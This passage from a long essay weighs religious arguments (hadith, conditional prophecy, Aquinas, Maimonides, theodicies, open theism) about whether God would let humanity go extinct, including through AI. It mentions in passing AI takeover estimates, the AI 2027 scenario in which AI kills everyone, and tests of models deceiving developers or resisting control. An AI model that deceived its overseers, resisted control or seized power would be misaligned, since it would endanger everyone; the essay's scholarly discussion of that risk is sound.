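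This is firmer evidence than Paul's "we who are alive", because Muhammad was describing a later generation of much worse people than his hearers. In another report in al-Bukhari's collection, two men spread out a cloth for sale, and the Hour comes before they can finish the deal. Taken literally, this would require a market as well as survivors, but Muhammad's point was that the end will come suddenly.

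In a sound report in *Musnad Ahmad ibn Hanbal*, another ninth-century collection, Muhammad says that the Hour will not come until nobody on earth says "Allah, Allah" any more. That condition would also be met if everyone were dead, so the report is evidence of survivors only when combined with the others.

### A group that holds to the truth

In *Sahih Muslim 1922* Muhammad promises that a group of Muslims will go on fighting for the religion until the Hour, and in *Sahih Muslim 1923* that they will remain triumphant until the Day of Judgment. These promises seem to contradict other reports that only the worst people will be left.

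In a conversation between two of Muhammad's companions, translated in The House of Islam's *Sahih Muslim*, Abdullah ibn Amr says that the Hour will come when only the worst people are left. Uqba ibn Amir answers that Abdullah knows better, but that he himself heard Muhammad promise that the faithful group would continue. Abdullah agrees, and explains that God will then send a wind that takes the soul of every believer and leaves the wicked to face the Hour. In CCI Study App's *Sahih Muslim, Hadith 1920*, the group lasts until God's "command" is carried out. The translator takes the command to be the resurrection, but al-Nawawi, the thirteenth-century author of the best-known commentary on the collection, took it to be the wind.

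If al-Nawawi is right, the promise to the faithful group covers the time up to the wind, and the reports about the worst of people cover the time after it, so there is no period before the Hour in which humanity could already be extinct. Permanent AI control is also hard to believe in, at least for Muslims who think the Dajjal and Jesus are still to come, because they expect Jesus to rule justly over a free people. Long subjection before then would still be possible, and so would mass death. In another report in *Sahih Muslim*, people fight over a mountain of gold uncovered by the Euphrates, and ninety-nine in every hundred of them are killed.

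Twelver Shia Muslims, who have their own collections of hadith, can reach a similar conclusion from their belief that the earth is never without an imam, a divinely chosen guide descended from Muhammad. They believe that the twelfth imam has been alive in hiding since the ninth century and will return. Human extinction would leave the earth without an imam.

Most Sunni theologians held that even a sound report gives probable knowledge, not certainty, if it has only a few transmitters at each stage. A Muslim who is 95% sure of these reports is in much the same position as the Christian who is nearly sure of her reading of Paul.

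### Famine, drowning and enemies

*Hadith on Ummah* (Abu Amina Elias, 2014) translates a sound report from *Sahih Muslim* in which Muhammad says that he asked God for three things for his *ummah*, the Muslim community. God granted his requests that neither famine nor drowning would destroy it, but refused his third request, that Muslims should not fight one another.

A longer report, passed on by Muhammad's freed slave Thawban, concerns an outside enemy instead of drowning. In *Sahih Muslim 2889 a*, Muhammad asks God not to let an outside enemy destroy his people "root and branch". According to Tohed's *Hadith 2889*, God grants this even if people from every part of the world unite against them, but adds that Muslims will kill and imprison one another. In al-Tirmidhi's version, which he graded between good and sound, the enemy does not reach the Muslims' "heart of power" (Hadith Unlocked,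 *Tribulations*). The Arabic word behind both translations literally means an egg, and by extension the core of a group. If it means the Muslims' seat of government, the promise has little to do with extinction, and they would have to explain how the Mongols could take Baghdad and kill the caliph in 1258.

God makes these promises only to Muslims, but if they are true, humanity would also survive these dangers, because some Muslims would. The promise about famine would apply even to a nuclear winter, in which most people would starve. It is less clear whether the promises cover an engineered virus, which is neither a famine nor, strictly, an enemy. A hostile AI might count as an enemy from outside, though less clearly if Muslims had helped to build it. The Arabic can also mean that God will hold off the enemy only *until* Muslims destroy one another, so they could forfeit the protection.

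### "A new creation"

In Qur'an 14:19 and 35:16, God warns that he can do away with people and bring a new creation if he wills. Commentators have often taken this to mean more obedient people, though the words could also mean some other kind of creature. In 47:38, God tells Muslims who are reluctant to give money for his cause that he can replace them with another people, which implies that humanity would carry on. Al-Tirmidhi records that when Muhammad's companions asked who these people would be, he pointed to Salman, a Persian.

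In these verses God claims the power to remove humanity without predicting that he will use it, which is compatible with a promise not to use it before the Hour. But in 35:15 he tells people that they need him and he does not need them, so a Muslim cannot argue that humanity will survive because God needs it. The guarantee that humanity will survive until the Hour has to rest on the hadith.

*Al-Mizan* (Llewellyn and Khalid, 2024), an Islamic covenant on the environment that grew out of a UN initiative, says that people cannot erase all life from the planet but may be starting a sixth mass extinction, which humans would probably not survive. It then cites God's warning that he can replace humanity with a new creation. *Al-Mizan* presents this as a warning and not as a doctrine about the Hour, but it treats human extinction as a real danger, and more than 300 Islamic institutions and other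 partners were invited to comment on it.

*Al-Mizan* also quotes 30:41, where God says that corruption has appeared on land and sea because of what people have done, so that they may taste some of the consequences and turn back. *Al-Mizan* finds hope in this, since it is not too late to turn back. The verse suggests punishment that stops short of extinction, because people feel only some of the consequences and must survive to change course. *Al-Mizan* also cites the ancient peoples of Ad, Thamud and Madyan as having destroyed themselves through corruption. In the Qur'an God destroys these peoples but each time rescues a prophet and those who believed him, so they are examples of civilisations ending, not the species.

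### God's decree and the camel

All the main schools of Islamic theology teach that God knew from eternity what people would do, but they disagree about who produces human actions. The Mutazilites, who flourished in Iraq between the eighth and eleventh centuries, held that people produce their own actions, since God could not justly punish them for actions he had produced. The followers of al-Ash'ari, who broke with the Mutazilites in the tenth century, held that God creates every action and a person only "acquires" it, which makes the person responsible for it. The school of al-Maturidi, a contemporary of al-Ash'ari, agreed that God creates the action but gave more weight to the person's own choice. Twelver Shia scholars quote the sixth imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq, as saying that the truth lies between compulsion and complete independence.

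The Ash'arites went further than Calvin, because most of them denied that created things have any causal power of their own. On their view, God creates the burning whenever fire meets cotton. If an AI killed everyone, then, God would be the only real cause of every death. This makes it harder to separate an end that people bring about from one that God brings about, and an Ash'arite would have to draw the line by asking who was to blame. Precautions would still make sense, because God normally acts in regular ways. *Al-Mizan* is closer to al-Maturidi in tone and stresses that people alone among creatures can choose whether to obey God.

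Muslims settled early on that belief in God's decree doesn't rule out avoiding danger. In a well-known report, the caliph Umar was travelling to Syria when he learned of a plague there and decided to turn back. One of his commanders asked whether he was fleeing from God's decree. Umar replied that they were fleeing from God's decree to God's decree, just as a man pastures his camels by God's decree whether he chooses a barren slope or a green one. Chrysippus gave much the same answer to the Idle Argument, which holds that action is pointless if everything is fated.

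The Arabic word *tawakkul* means relying on God, and Muslims often explain it with a story about a camel. A man asked Muhammad whether he should tie his camel and rely on God, or leave it loose and rely on God. Muhammad answered, "Tie it and rely on God." The story's chain of transmission is not among the strongest. Al-Tirmidhi, who recorded the story, noted that an earlier critic had rejected it. Later scholars have accepted it because a similar report was passed down through a different chain.

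Unlike Paul, the man with the camel had no promise of a good outcome, so his case is simpler. The story therefore applies most directly to disasters that God has not ruled out, such as a collapse that kills billions. Muslims who are sure that some people will live to see the Hour need a further reason to try to prevent extinction itself.

### The vicegerent and the seedling

Many Muslims find that reason in the role God gave humanity. In Qur'an 2:30, God tells the angels that he is placing a *khalifa* on earth. The word can mean a deputy, which is why translators often use "vicegerent", or a successor, which some commentators took to mean generations who succeed one another. The angels ask whether he will put someone there who will spread corruption and shed blood. God does not deny it, but answers that he knows what they do not. In 33:72, he offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the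 mountains. They refuse it out of fear, and human beings take it on. Neither verse settles how long humanity will last.

*Al-Mizan* interprets the trust that humans accepted as moral responsibility before God, and vicegerency as a test more than a privilege. It argues that people must protect the earth from themselves, and that their care should extend to every generation until the Day of Resurrection. It also calls on governments to condemn and eliminate nuclear weapons. If humans caused their own extinction, they would end the trust early by failing to fulfil it.

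Towards the end, they cite Muhammad's saying that if the Hour comes while you have a palm shoot in your hand, you should plant it. In Tohed's *Hadith 12902*, from Ahmad ibn Hanbal's collection, the instruction has no conditions, and the editors call its chain of transmission sound. Al-Bukhari's version, in a chapter called *Attending to this world*, says to plant the shoot if you can do so before the Hour comes. Al-Albani, an influential twentieth-century hadith critic, graded that version sound too, according to Amrayn's *Al-Adab Al-Mufrad 479*.

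A modern Urdu commentary, which Tohed gives in English, concludes that people should plant trees for those who come after them, and complains that Muslim leaders plan only for benefits they will live to see. This is good advice but does not fit the story, in which nobody will come after the planter. A palm takes years to bear fruit, so the person cannot hope to achieve anything on earth by planting it. Muhammad seems to mean that a good act is worth doing whatever happens next. On that view, a Muslim who is certain that humanity will survive until the Hour still has a duty to help preserve it, and so does one who fears that the effort will fail.

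### Muslim writers on AI

Muslim scholars have written a good deal about AI since 2023, mostly on law, ethics and what makes humans distinctive. Few seem to have asked whether God would allow AI to destroy humanity, and no Muslim essay on that question is well known.

Some sources briefly mention the warnings about AI. Noordin and Zailan (2025), in a Malaysian journal, say that the concerns of Hinton and others match Islamic teaching on accountability. *Humanity and AI*, an article in Al Hakam, cites Hinton and the 2023 statement on extinction risk in a section headed "The beginning of our extinction?". Another Al Hakam contributor, the Nigerian engineering graduate Olaniyi, asks whether AI is the beginning of the end. Al Hakam belongs to the Ahmadiyya community, whom most other Muslims do not accept as Muslims, so its articles are weak evidence of wider Muslim opinion.

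Legal scholars have written more about ordinary risks. Nawi (2023), in *Exploring Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence Research*, proposes judging AI by the aims of Islamic law, which include protecting life, and calls for an Islamic ethical framework that does not yet exist. Yaqeen Institute's *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* recommends a legal method for weighing benefits against harms. This could lead to a strict rule on dangerous systems. *Al-Mizan* applies the same principle to genetic engineering, noting that Islamic law forbids things whose harm exceeds their good, such as wine and gambling.

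In *The Future and the Artificial*, Chaudhary (2024) is more worried about idolatry than extinction. He compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who seemed to bring staffs to life, and large language models to the golden calf, which people made by melting down their own valuables. He regards artificial general intelligence as a fantasy that serves the powerful, and wants people and communities to be free to refuse AI without being disadvantaged. Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?* claims that a consensus is growing in centres of technology that artificial creatures will soon replace humanity. The claim is exaggerated, since many researchers who fear extinction are trying to prevent it, but some technologists do welcome the idea of a successor species.

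*Answering Divine Love* comes closest to the question of permanent control by AI. Classical Sunni commentators held that humans differ from angels partly in their vicegerency, or stewardship, of the earth. The article argues that a superintelligence would remove that distinction, and draws instead on the medieval mystic Ibn al-Arabi, who held that people are distinctive in how fully they can respond to God's love. People could keep that capacity under machine rule. But if vicegerency is a duty for which people must answer to God, as *Al-Mizan* maintains, they could not hand it over to a machine, and building one that took it from them would breach the trust.

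## Whether prophecies depend on what people do

Believers who expect humanity to survive until the end rely on predictions such as those of Paul about the living, the Hebrew prophets about the Messiah and Muhammad about the Hour. They usually assume that these will come true whatever people do. But the Bible contains predictions that did not come true, and its writers did not conclude that the prophets were frauds. A conditional prophecy is a prediction whose fulfilment depends on how its hearers respond. People could forfeit a conditional promise of survival or avert the doom in a conditional warning.

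### Jonah at Nineveh

In the Book of Jonah, God sends Jonah to the Assyrian city of Nineveh, where he announces that in "forty more days" the city "will be overturned." *He Gave Us Prophets*, a devotional from the Bible app YouVersion, points out that the warning has no conditions. The people fast anyway, and the king orders everyone to give up violence in the hope that God might still relent. God spares the city.

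Jonah is furious when God spares Nineveh. He tells God that he ran away in the first place because he knew God was merciful and would relent. Both Jonah and the people of Nineveh acted as if the prophecy had a condition, although he had stated none. The rabbis of the Talmud noticed that the Hebrew verb for "overturned" can also describe a change of heart, in which case the prediction came true. But the narrator says plainly that God did not carry out the disaster he had threatened.

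A prophecy may therefore be conditional even when it contains no "if". But the prophecy about Nineveh was a threat, and promises might work differently.

### The potter's clay

In Jeremiah 18, God sends the prophet to watch a potter reshape a spoiled pot, and then explains how he treats nations. If he announces he will destroy a nation and it turns from evil, he will relent. If he announces he will build one up and it does evil, he will reconsider the good he intended. On this wording, God's promises are conditional as well as his threats.

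This is a serious problem for the guarantee view, because if the same rule covered the promise of survival, people who recklessly built dangerous machines could lose God's protection. But Jeremiah is talking about single nations, which God can replace. Later in the same book, God promises that Israel will last as long as the sun and moon keep their order, without offering to reconsider. The promise to Noah already allows for human wickedness. Jeremiah's rule applies even less to Paul's words about the living at Christ's return, because Paul is describing how an event will go, not offering a reward. Jeremiah 18 shows that some promises are conditional, but it doesn't settle which ones are.

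### Aquinas on outcomes and causes

Aquinas asked in *Prophecy*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, q.171), whether a prophet sent by God can say something false. Two biblical cases seemed to show that he can. Jonah said Nineveh would be overthrown, but God spared the city when its people repented. Isaiah told King Hezekiah that he would die, but Hezekiah prayed and received fifteen more years.

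Aquinas answered that God knows future events in two ways. He sees them as they will happen, and he sees the present causes that lead towards them, which other causes may still interrupt. God always has both kinds of knowledge but may give a prophet only one. Isaiah meant that Hezekiah's body was in a state that leads to death, and Jonah meant that Nineveh deserved destruction. Both statements were true when the prophets made them. The Dominican theologian Simon Gaine compares such prophecies to a doctor's prognosis, which can be sound even if a new drug saves the patient (*The Veracity of Prophecy and Christ's Knowledge*, 2016).

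In *The Division of Prophecy* (q.174), Aquinas sorts prophecies into three kinds. A prophecy of denunciation, or threat, reveals where causes are leading, and it sometimes goes unfulfilled. The other two kinds always come true. A prophecy of predestination reveals what God himself will do, such as the virgin birth, and a prophecy of foreknowledge reveals what people will freely do. Aquinas classes the promises in Jeremiah 18 with threats because they are true in the same way. He says the class is named for threats because God is readier to soften a punishment than to withdraw a benefit.

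Christ's return is God's own act, so a prophecy of it would belong to the kind Aquinas calls predestination. Whether anyone is alive to see it depends partly on human choices, so a prophecy that people will survive until then looks more like foreknowledge. Survival would be certain in either case, and the promise of it could fail only if it were the same kind of prophecy as the threat to Nineveh. Aquinas gives no test for telling the kinds apart before the event.

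His distinction removes the apparent contradiction between the guarantee view and the warnings about AI. Isaiah told Hezekiah the truth about his illness even though God knew he would recover. A researcher who says that present methods lead to extinction may likewise be right about the causes, even if God knows that someone will step in. Some of Christiano's figures have this form, because they assume that nobody slows down. A Christian who is certain that humanity will survive can accept such an estimate as a description of the danger, and need reject only the claim that extinction might actually happen.

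### Maimonides on threats and promises

In his law code (*Foundations of the Torah* 10:4), Maimonides says that a prophet who foretells war, famine or someone's death is not discredited if the event does not happen, since God is merciful and the people may have repented. But a prophet who promises something good that does not happen is a false prophet, because God never takes back a good decree, even a conditional one. Maimonides cites Jeremiah's dispute with Hananiah, who had promised that Babylon's power would soon collapse. Jeremiah replied that people can recognise a prophet of peace only when his words come true.

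The notes to an English edition, *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 10*, explain why Maimonides held that God keeps every promise he has had a prophet proclaim in public. If sin could cancel such a promise, a false prophet could always blame the people's sins when his promise failed, and nobody could test him. Maimonides accepted that sin can cancel a promise God makes to one person in private. God had promised to be with the patriarch Jacob, yet Jacob was afraid to meet his brother Esau, and the rabbis explained that he feared his sins had cost him the promise.

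Under this rule, the promise of survival holds, but people can avert the doom that other prophecies foretell. This suits people who hold the guarantee view and also want to prevent catastrophe. Maimonides' reason for the rule does not fit the promise of survival very well, though, because nobody would be left to notice if that promise failed. A believer who extends the rule to that promise has to rely on God's faithfulness instead, as most believers would.

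Maimonides also has to explain Jeremiah 18, where God says he may withdraw a good he has spoken of. Hasdai Crescas, a Spanish Jewish philosopher who died around 1410, suggested that Jeremiah meant only good things that God had considered but not yet promised through a prophet. This reading is strained because God announces the good in that passage. Joseph ibn Caspi, a fourteenth-century commentator from Provence, rejected Maimonides's distinction. According to the blog post *How is the failed negative prophecy exclusion encoded in Shofetim?* (2011), he thought a prophecy of good or bad news could go unfulfilled only if the prophet had attached an explicit condition. Nineveh is a difficult case for him because Jonah attached none. The nineteenth-century commentator Malbim went furthest, holding that a prophecy reveals what should happen if nobody sins, which would mean that people could forfeit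 any promise.

Muslims have had a similar debate. In Qur'an 10:98, Jonah's people are the one town whose late repentance saved it. Most Sunni theologians came to believe that God may choose not to carry out a threat but never breaks a promise, while the Mutazilites thought his justice required him to carry out both. The reports that the worst of people will be alive at the Hour are neither threats nor promises, so this debate hardly affects them.

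### Does the date of the end depend on people?

Jesus told his disciples that their generation would not pass away until "all these things" had happened, apparently including his return. Christopher Hays, in *Was Jesus Wrong About the Eschaton?*, opens with Harold Camping, an American broadcaster who announced that Christ would return on 21 May 2011. Hays thinks such announcements will continue because the New Testament writers did expect the return soon. He rejects the biblical scholar N. T. Wright's view that Jesus meant only the fall of Jerusalem and his own enthronement in heaven. He agrees with the historians Dale Allison and Bart Ehrman that Jesus expected the end within decades, but rejects their inference that Jesus was simply wrong.

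Hays and four colleagues argue in *When the Son of Man Didn't Come* (2016) that the timing of Jesus's return depends on what people do. C. A. Strine, their Old Testament specialist, finds conditional prophecy in Jeremiah, Jonah and Joel, and elsewhere in the ancient Near East. He compares a prophet to a parent who warns a child about crossing the road. Hays sets out the Christian evidence in *The New Testament Tells Us Why Jesus Hasn't Come Back*. According to 2 Peter, God is delaying so that more people can repent, and holy lives hasten the day. In Acts 3, Peter tells a crowd in Jerusalem to repent so that God may send the Messiah. Hays also argues that Jesus would not have told his disciples to pray "your kingdom come" if the date were already settled. That is the weakest of these arguments, because two verses earlier in Matthew, Jesus says that God knows what people need before they ask,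 and he tells them to ask anyway.

Early Christian writers give the proposal some support. *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, in which Wygnański follows Hays, quotes Justin Martyr, who wrote in the second century that God was putting off the world's destruction because of the Christians in it. It also quotes Tertullian, who listed "the delay of the final consummation" among the things Christians prayed for. Elsewhere Tertullian complained that some Christians prayed for delay when they should have prayed for the end to come sooner. Cyprian, a third-century bishop of Carthage, thought that the Lord's Prayer hastened the end. These writers disagreed about whether to pray for delay, but they seem to have thought that prayer could affect the date. None of these passages suggests that the end might never come.

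Gaine objects that Hays and his colleagues confuse a prophecy's success with its truth. Jonah's warning succeeded because the city repented, but that does not make it true. Hays says that Jesus assumed people would respond rightly but does not explain why, and the assumption would still have been a mistake. Gaine uses Aquinas to repair the account, suggesting that Jesus may have known that the preaching of the kingdom, and people's response to it, were leading towards an early end, without the date being settled. He admits that Aquinas himself read these sayings differently. Another difficulty is that in Mark 13, Jesus follows his saying about "this generation" by declaring that heaven and earth will pass away but his words will not, which would be odd if his hearers could postpone what he forecast.

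Even if Hays is right, only the date is conditional, and people can hasten or delay the end but not cancel it. But if Christ's return is waiting for people to repent and everyone dies, nobody will be left to repent, so the wait could never end. One solution is that God will not let this happen. Another is that Christ would return as the last people were dying, since 2 Peter explains the delay as time for repentance, and there would be no reason to allow more of it. Wygnański does not think believers can presume such a rescue. Hays's proposal does not settle the matter, but it removes the comfort of thinking that the end must be near and humanity need only survive a little longer. If the date can move, humanity might have to survive for thousands of years.

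### Warnings that aim to prove false

Secular writers have also issued prophecies that they hoped would fail. Günther Anders said that he and others who warned of nuclear war were prophets of the apocalypse only in order to be wrong. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher, argued that when a new technology may threaten humanity's existence and experts disagree about it, people have a duty to give more weight to the worse forecast. He held that nobody has the right to stake everyone's future on an improvement, though such a gamble might be justified to escape an equal evil. He also thought it would be unjust to mock the alarmists if things turned out well, since that might be because of their warnings.

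Jonas's rule is easiest to apply when the benefits are merely attractive, such as greater wealth. Some AI developers argue that humanity needs advanced AI to survive other dangers, such as engineered diseases, and would claim Jonas's exception. Anyone disputing that claim would still have to compare the probabilities. The rule also doesn't specify how unlikely a disaster must be before people may ignore it.

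The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks people fail to act against a coming catastrophe because they do not believe what they know. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he proposes that they treat the catastrophe as fated, look back on it from the future, and use the time that remains to prevent it. He likes to retell a story by Anders about Noah, whose neighbours ignore his warnings. Noah puts on mourning clothes and tells them he is grieving for them, because they will die tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, so that the prediction may become false.

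Dupuy's proposal seems to contradict itself, because a catastrophe that people can prevent is not fated. He answers that people need a picture of the future terrible and credible enough to make them prevent it "barring an accident", and that the chance of an accident keeps the threat real. But Dupuy's view is harder to hold than the one Christians find in Paul's shipwreck, because God's plan could include the actions that kept his promise, while a fated disaster cannot include the actions that prevent it. The king of Nineveh acted because he thought the city might still be saved, and he did not need to believe in fate to do so.

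### Judging a warner

In Deuteronomy 18:22, Moses tells the Israelites that if a prophet's prediction does not come true, God did not send him. By that test Jonah was a false prophet, because Nineveh was not destroyed as he had predicted. When Jeremiah predicted the ruin of the Temple, some of his contemporaries wanted to put him to death. The elders recalled that Micah had made much the same prediction and that God had relented after Hezekiah prayed. They did not take Jerusalem's survival as proof that Micah was a false prophet.

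This leniency lets any false prophet say that his warning worked. Aquinas's account suggests a better test, which is whether the causes were as the warner described them. The warning by chemists in the 1970s that industrial gases would destroy the ozone layer passes this test. Scientists found the damage, governments restricted the gases, and in 2009 a team led by NASA's Paul Newman calculated that without the restrictions two-thirds of the ozone would have been destroyed by 2065. The warning that computers would fail at the start of 2000 does less well. Firms and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, but countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures.

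Some writers on AI state their warnings as conditions. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a conditional prophecy. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so if they persuade people, nobody will test their prediction. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and AI kills everyone. In the other, the leading company slows down and people keep control, though a few of them hold most of it. These warnings are closer to Jeremiah's potter than to Jonah, because the writers state the choice.

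A warning about AI can also speed up the development it warns against. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate the building of powerful AI, partly by interesting people in it, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Jonah's warning did not carry this risk, because nobody in Nineveh would have tried to bring on the destruction sooner.

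People can check much of a warning about AI before any catastrophe, for instance by testing whether models deceive their developers or resist control. Safe years are also evidence against the warning, though weaker evidence than sceptics may suppose. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the next year, as Christiano does, and another gives 0.1%. If the year passes safely, an observer who trusted them equally should give the first a 47% chance of being right and the second 53%. If both repeat their forecasts every year and ten years pass safely, the first forecaster's chance of being right falls to about 26%. Those figures assume that nobody acted on the warning. If governments had slowed the work, the safe years would be even weaker evidence about whether the danger had been real.

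## Whether a good God would permit a self-inflicted extinction

Believers who find no promise of survival in scripture may still infer from God's character that he would not let humanity die out. If God loves people and can do anything, they argue, he would surely not let a few engineers end the human race by mistake.

### The problem of evil, applied to extinction

A theodicy is an account of why a good and almighty God would permit evil. For extinction, the problem that a theodicy has to solve has three steps:

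1. If God is almighty, he can stop any human mistake from killing everyone.
2. If God is good, he will stop it unless he has a sufficient reason not to.
3. So if people wipe themselves out, either God had a sufficient reason to let them, or there is no good and almighty God.

Someone who is sure that a good God could have no sufficient reason to permit human extinction can be confident that he would prevent it, but an extinction would then prove that her God does not exist. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that such a God exists, and a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone if he does not. Extinction should reduce her belief in him to zero, though she would not be alive to revise it. If humanity comes through safely, her belief should rise only to about 53%, because humanity would probably have survived anyway.

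Theodicies propose reasons God might have for permitting evil. If such a reason would justify him in allowing human extinction, he might act on it, so a believer who accepts it should be less confident that he will prevent extinction.

An AI accident is also an awkward kind of evil to explain. *God, Evil, and Justification* sets out one definition on which moral evils are those that people bring about intentionally, such as armed robbery, and natural evils include flood damage. An accidental extinction by AI would fit neither description, because people's free decisions would have led to the deaths without anyone intending them. The believer has to explain why God would let carelessness do so much harm.

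### The free-will defence

Defenders of the free-will reply say that God wanted creatures who could love him and each other freely, and that he cannot give people real choices while ensuring that they never choose badly. George Pitcher, an Anglican priest and journalist, applied the idea to AI in *Premier Christianity* after the 2023 statement on extinction, writing that Christians may well worship a God "capable of letting humanity, in its free will, destroy itself" and then starting again from nothing. In the discussion beneath *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, Wygnański calls this a "species-level freedom-to-fail", though scripture seems to foresee the loss of individuals, not of the species.

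Most of the victims would have had no say, which weakens this defence as it does Wygnański's comparison of humanity to a person. About two billion people now alive are under fifteen, and babies in the womb have made no choices. If God lets people do harm because he values freedom, it is strange that he would let a few of them end everyone's freedom on earth.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne has argued that it is good for people to be deeply responsible for one another, which they could not be if their choices never hurt anyone else. That may explain why God lets parents neglect their children. It is harder to see why deep responsibility would require the power to kill eight billion people, since a surgeon has it and can kill only one patient at a time. Swinburne's defenders could answer that any limit on harm would be arbitrary, since people would always ask why God had not set it lower.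 But a limit that ruled out extinction would not be arbitrary, because extinction would leave nobody on earth to make choices.

God could also respect the engineers' freedom and still stop the machine, by letting them release a dangerous system and then letting its hardware fail. To rule this out, a defender has to say that freedom also requires choices to have their normal consequences. This has some merit, because engineers who learned that dangerous machines always broke down in time would stop being careful. But a single rescue that looked like a power cut would not teach them to expect another.

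### Soul-making

In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), the British philosopher John Hick argued that God created people immature and put them in a world with real dangers so that they could grow into courage and compassion. He traced the idea to Irenaeus, a second-century bishop. His argument explains well why God would allow AI to become dangerous, since people learn little responsibility from things that cannot hurt anyone.

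John Hick's soul-making theodicy, which holds that people mature by facing hardship, explains why God would permit the danger better than why he would let it end in extinction. People who live through a famine or a war may be better for it, but extinction would leave no survivors to grow. Hick thought that people go on developing after death, so the victims could still become what God wants them to be. But nobody new would be born to begin developing. And if souls can mature in another life, it is less clear why they need a world this dangerous.

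The threat also need not be real, as long as it seems real to the people who face it. A trainee pilot learns from a simulator because she forgets that she cannot crash. God could have decided to prevent extinction and told nobody, so that people would take the danger seriously and still be safe. A believer who accepts this has some reason to expect a rescue, but not to expect God to have announced it in scripture.

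### Sceptical theism

Sceptical theists say that people are in no position to judge what reasons God might have for allowing suffering. They developed the view largely in answer to the philosopher William Rowe, whose best-known example is a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and dies slowly. Rowe could see no greater good that required its suffering and concluded that there probably was none. In 1984 Stephen Wykstra replied by comparing people to infants, who cannot understand why their parents let them undergo painful treatment. If God's knowledge exceeds ours as a parent's exceeds a baby's, our failure to see a reason is no evidence that he lacks one.

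Sceptical theists hold that we cannot tell what God might have reason to permit. They need not lose faith at the prospect of human extinction, but they also cannot argue that God would have no reason to allow it and will therefore prevent it. They could still rely on a promise of survival, if they think God has made one. Some critics say that their scepticism undermines promises too, because for all they know, God has a reason to let people believe a promise he has not made. Sceptical theists usually reply that they know God is truthful through faith or revelation, not by working out his reasons.

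### Open theism and responsible risk

Open theists agree with the free-will defence. They hold that free choices are undecided, even for God, until people make them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Theism* explains that on this view God may intervene at any time, but cannot both respect people's freedom and guarantee what they will freely do, so he took a risk when he created them. Johannes Grössl (2025), in *Providence as “Responsible Risk-Taking”*, examines how God might limit that risk.

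Open theists like to compare God to a chess master who does not know which moves an amateur will make but knows that he will win. Grössl, a theologian at the University of Paderborn, finds this and similar comparisons inadequate because they do not explain how God could make sure that humanity does not destroy itself. To guarantee that, God would have to be ready to override a person's freedom to stop them from starting a third world war. Grössl therefore looks for ways in which God could reduce the risk without removing it.

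God could limit how free people are. Perhaps character, upbringing and chance settle many of our decisions, and we choose freely only at certain moments. God has also made people mortal, so no tyrant can do harm forever. Such limits would help God predict the near future, but Grössl thinks harmful habits can build up over generations in ways that even God could not foresee. An AI system would weaken the limit that mortality sets, because it could copy itself and would never have to die.

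God could also reserve the right to step in, though open theists disagree about this. The stricter ones hold that you were never free if someone can take your freedom back whenever you misuse it. Others think God may change the consequences of a free choice as long as the person never finds out. Grössl points out that this second position makes evil harder to explain, because a God who can secretly correct the results of bad choices could have stopped murders and genocides, saving many people by limiting only a few.

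Between these positions, Grössl considers a God who makes slight changes to chance events. This would let God correct results that nobody intended or could have foreseen, without taking away anyone's responsibility. But Grössl makes an exception for people whose ignorance is their own fault. If that is right, God could save humanity from engineers who didn't know their system was dangerous, but not from engineers who had ignored warnings. By late 2026 few AI developers could claim to have had no warning. It seems perverse that children should lose God's protection because the engineers who put them in danger had been warned.

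Grössl says God's safest strategy is to act only through people who freely let him. God would guide their thoughts and strengthen them to do what is right, and his influence would grow with the number of believers, especially believers in powerful positions. Even an atheist of good will might respond to him a little without knowing it. Grössl says that one can believe on this basis that God already has enough influence to guide humanity towards a good future, but he offers no evidence that God does, and he accepts that there is no guarantee.

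Critics of open theism often say that a God who foresaw everything would be better placed to prevent disasters. Grössl denies this because, if God already knows that an extinction will happen, it is too late for him to use that knowledge to stop it. Molina's view would give God a real advantage, since he would know what people would do before choosing which world to create, but Grössl agrees with the critics of that view.

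Grössl does not set a limit on how much risk a good God could responsibly take. He asks whether God would intervene if someone were about to destroy all of humanity, and leaves the question open. His account of God's aims suggests two answers. If God's aim is that some creatures freely come to love him, extinction now would not make his project a failure, because more than a hundred billion people have already lived, and Grössl thinks God may complete the relationship with them after death. But he also considers the argument that God must stop the few from destroying the freedom of the many, and by that standard no outcome on earth could be worse than extinction.

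People usually judge a risk by whether those exposed to it agreed, and nobody agrees to be created. They also consider its size, and even a small risk adds up if it continues. With a 1% chance of extinction each century, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving ten thousand years. If God cannot guarantee survival, a responsible God would presumably be relying on people to reduce the danger to nearly zero.

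### Process theology

Process theologians, who follow the English philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, deny that God could stop an extinction by himself. According to opentheism.info, they hold that God acts in the world only by persuasion.

The American theologian Thomas Jay Oord reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *God Can’t Stop Climate Change Singlehandedly*. He argues that God's nature is love and that love does not control, so God cannot control anyone or anything. In *Problems with Sanders’s View of Providence*, he criticises the open theist John Sanders for saying that God permits evils he could have prevented. Oord thinks a perfectly loving God would prevent a rape and protect a vulnerable planet if he could.

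Oord's view solves the problem of evil more completely than the free-will defence does. His God can control neither objects nor people, so the question of why God did not make the AI's hardware fail does not arise. Oord also thinks that believing God could have stopped an evil alone, and chose not to, discourages people from fighting it.

But love sometimes does control, as when a father drags his daughter out of the path of a car. He overrides her choice, and nobody thinks him unloving. The Center for Open and Relational Theology's *Amipotence and the Nature of Agency* makes the idea that love never controls look more plausible than it is, because its examples, such as bullying and manipulation, are all cases where control does harm. Oord has answered elsewhere that God has no body with which to pull anyone out of the road. That may be so, but it is a different argument from the one about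 love, and it would apply to an unloving God too.

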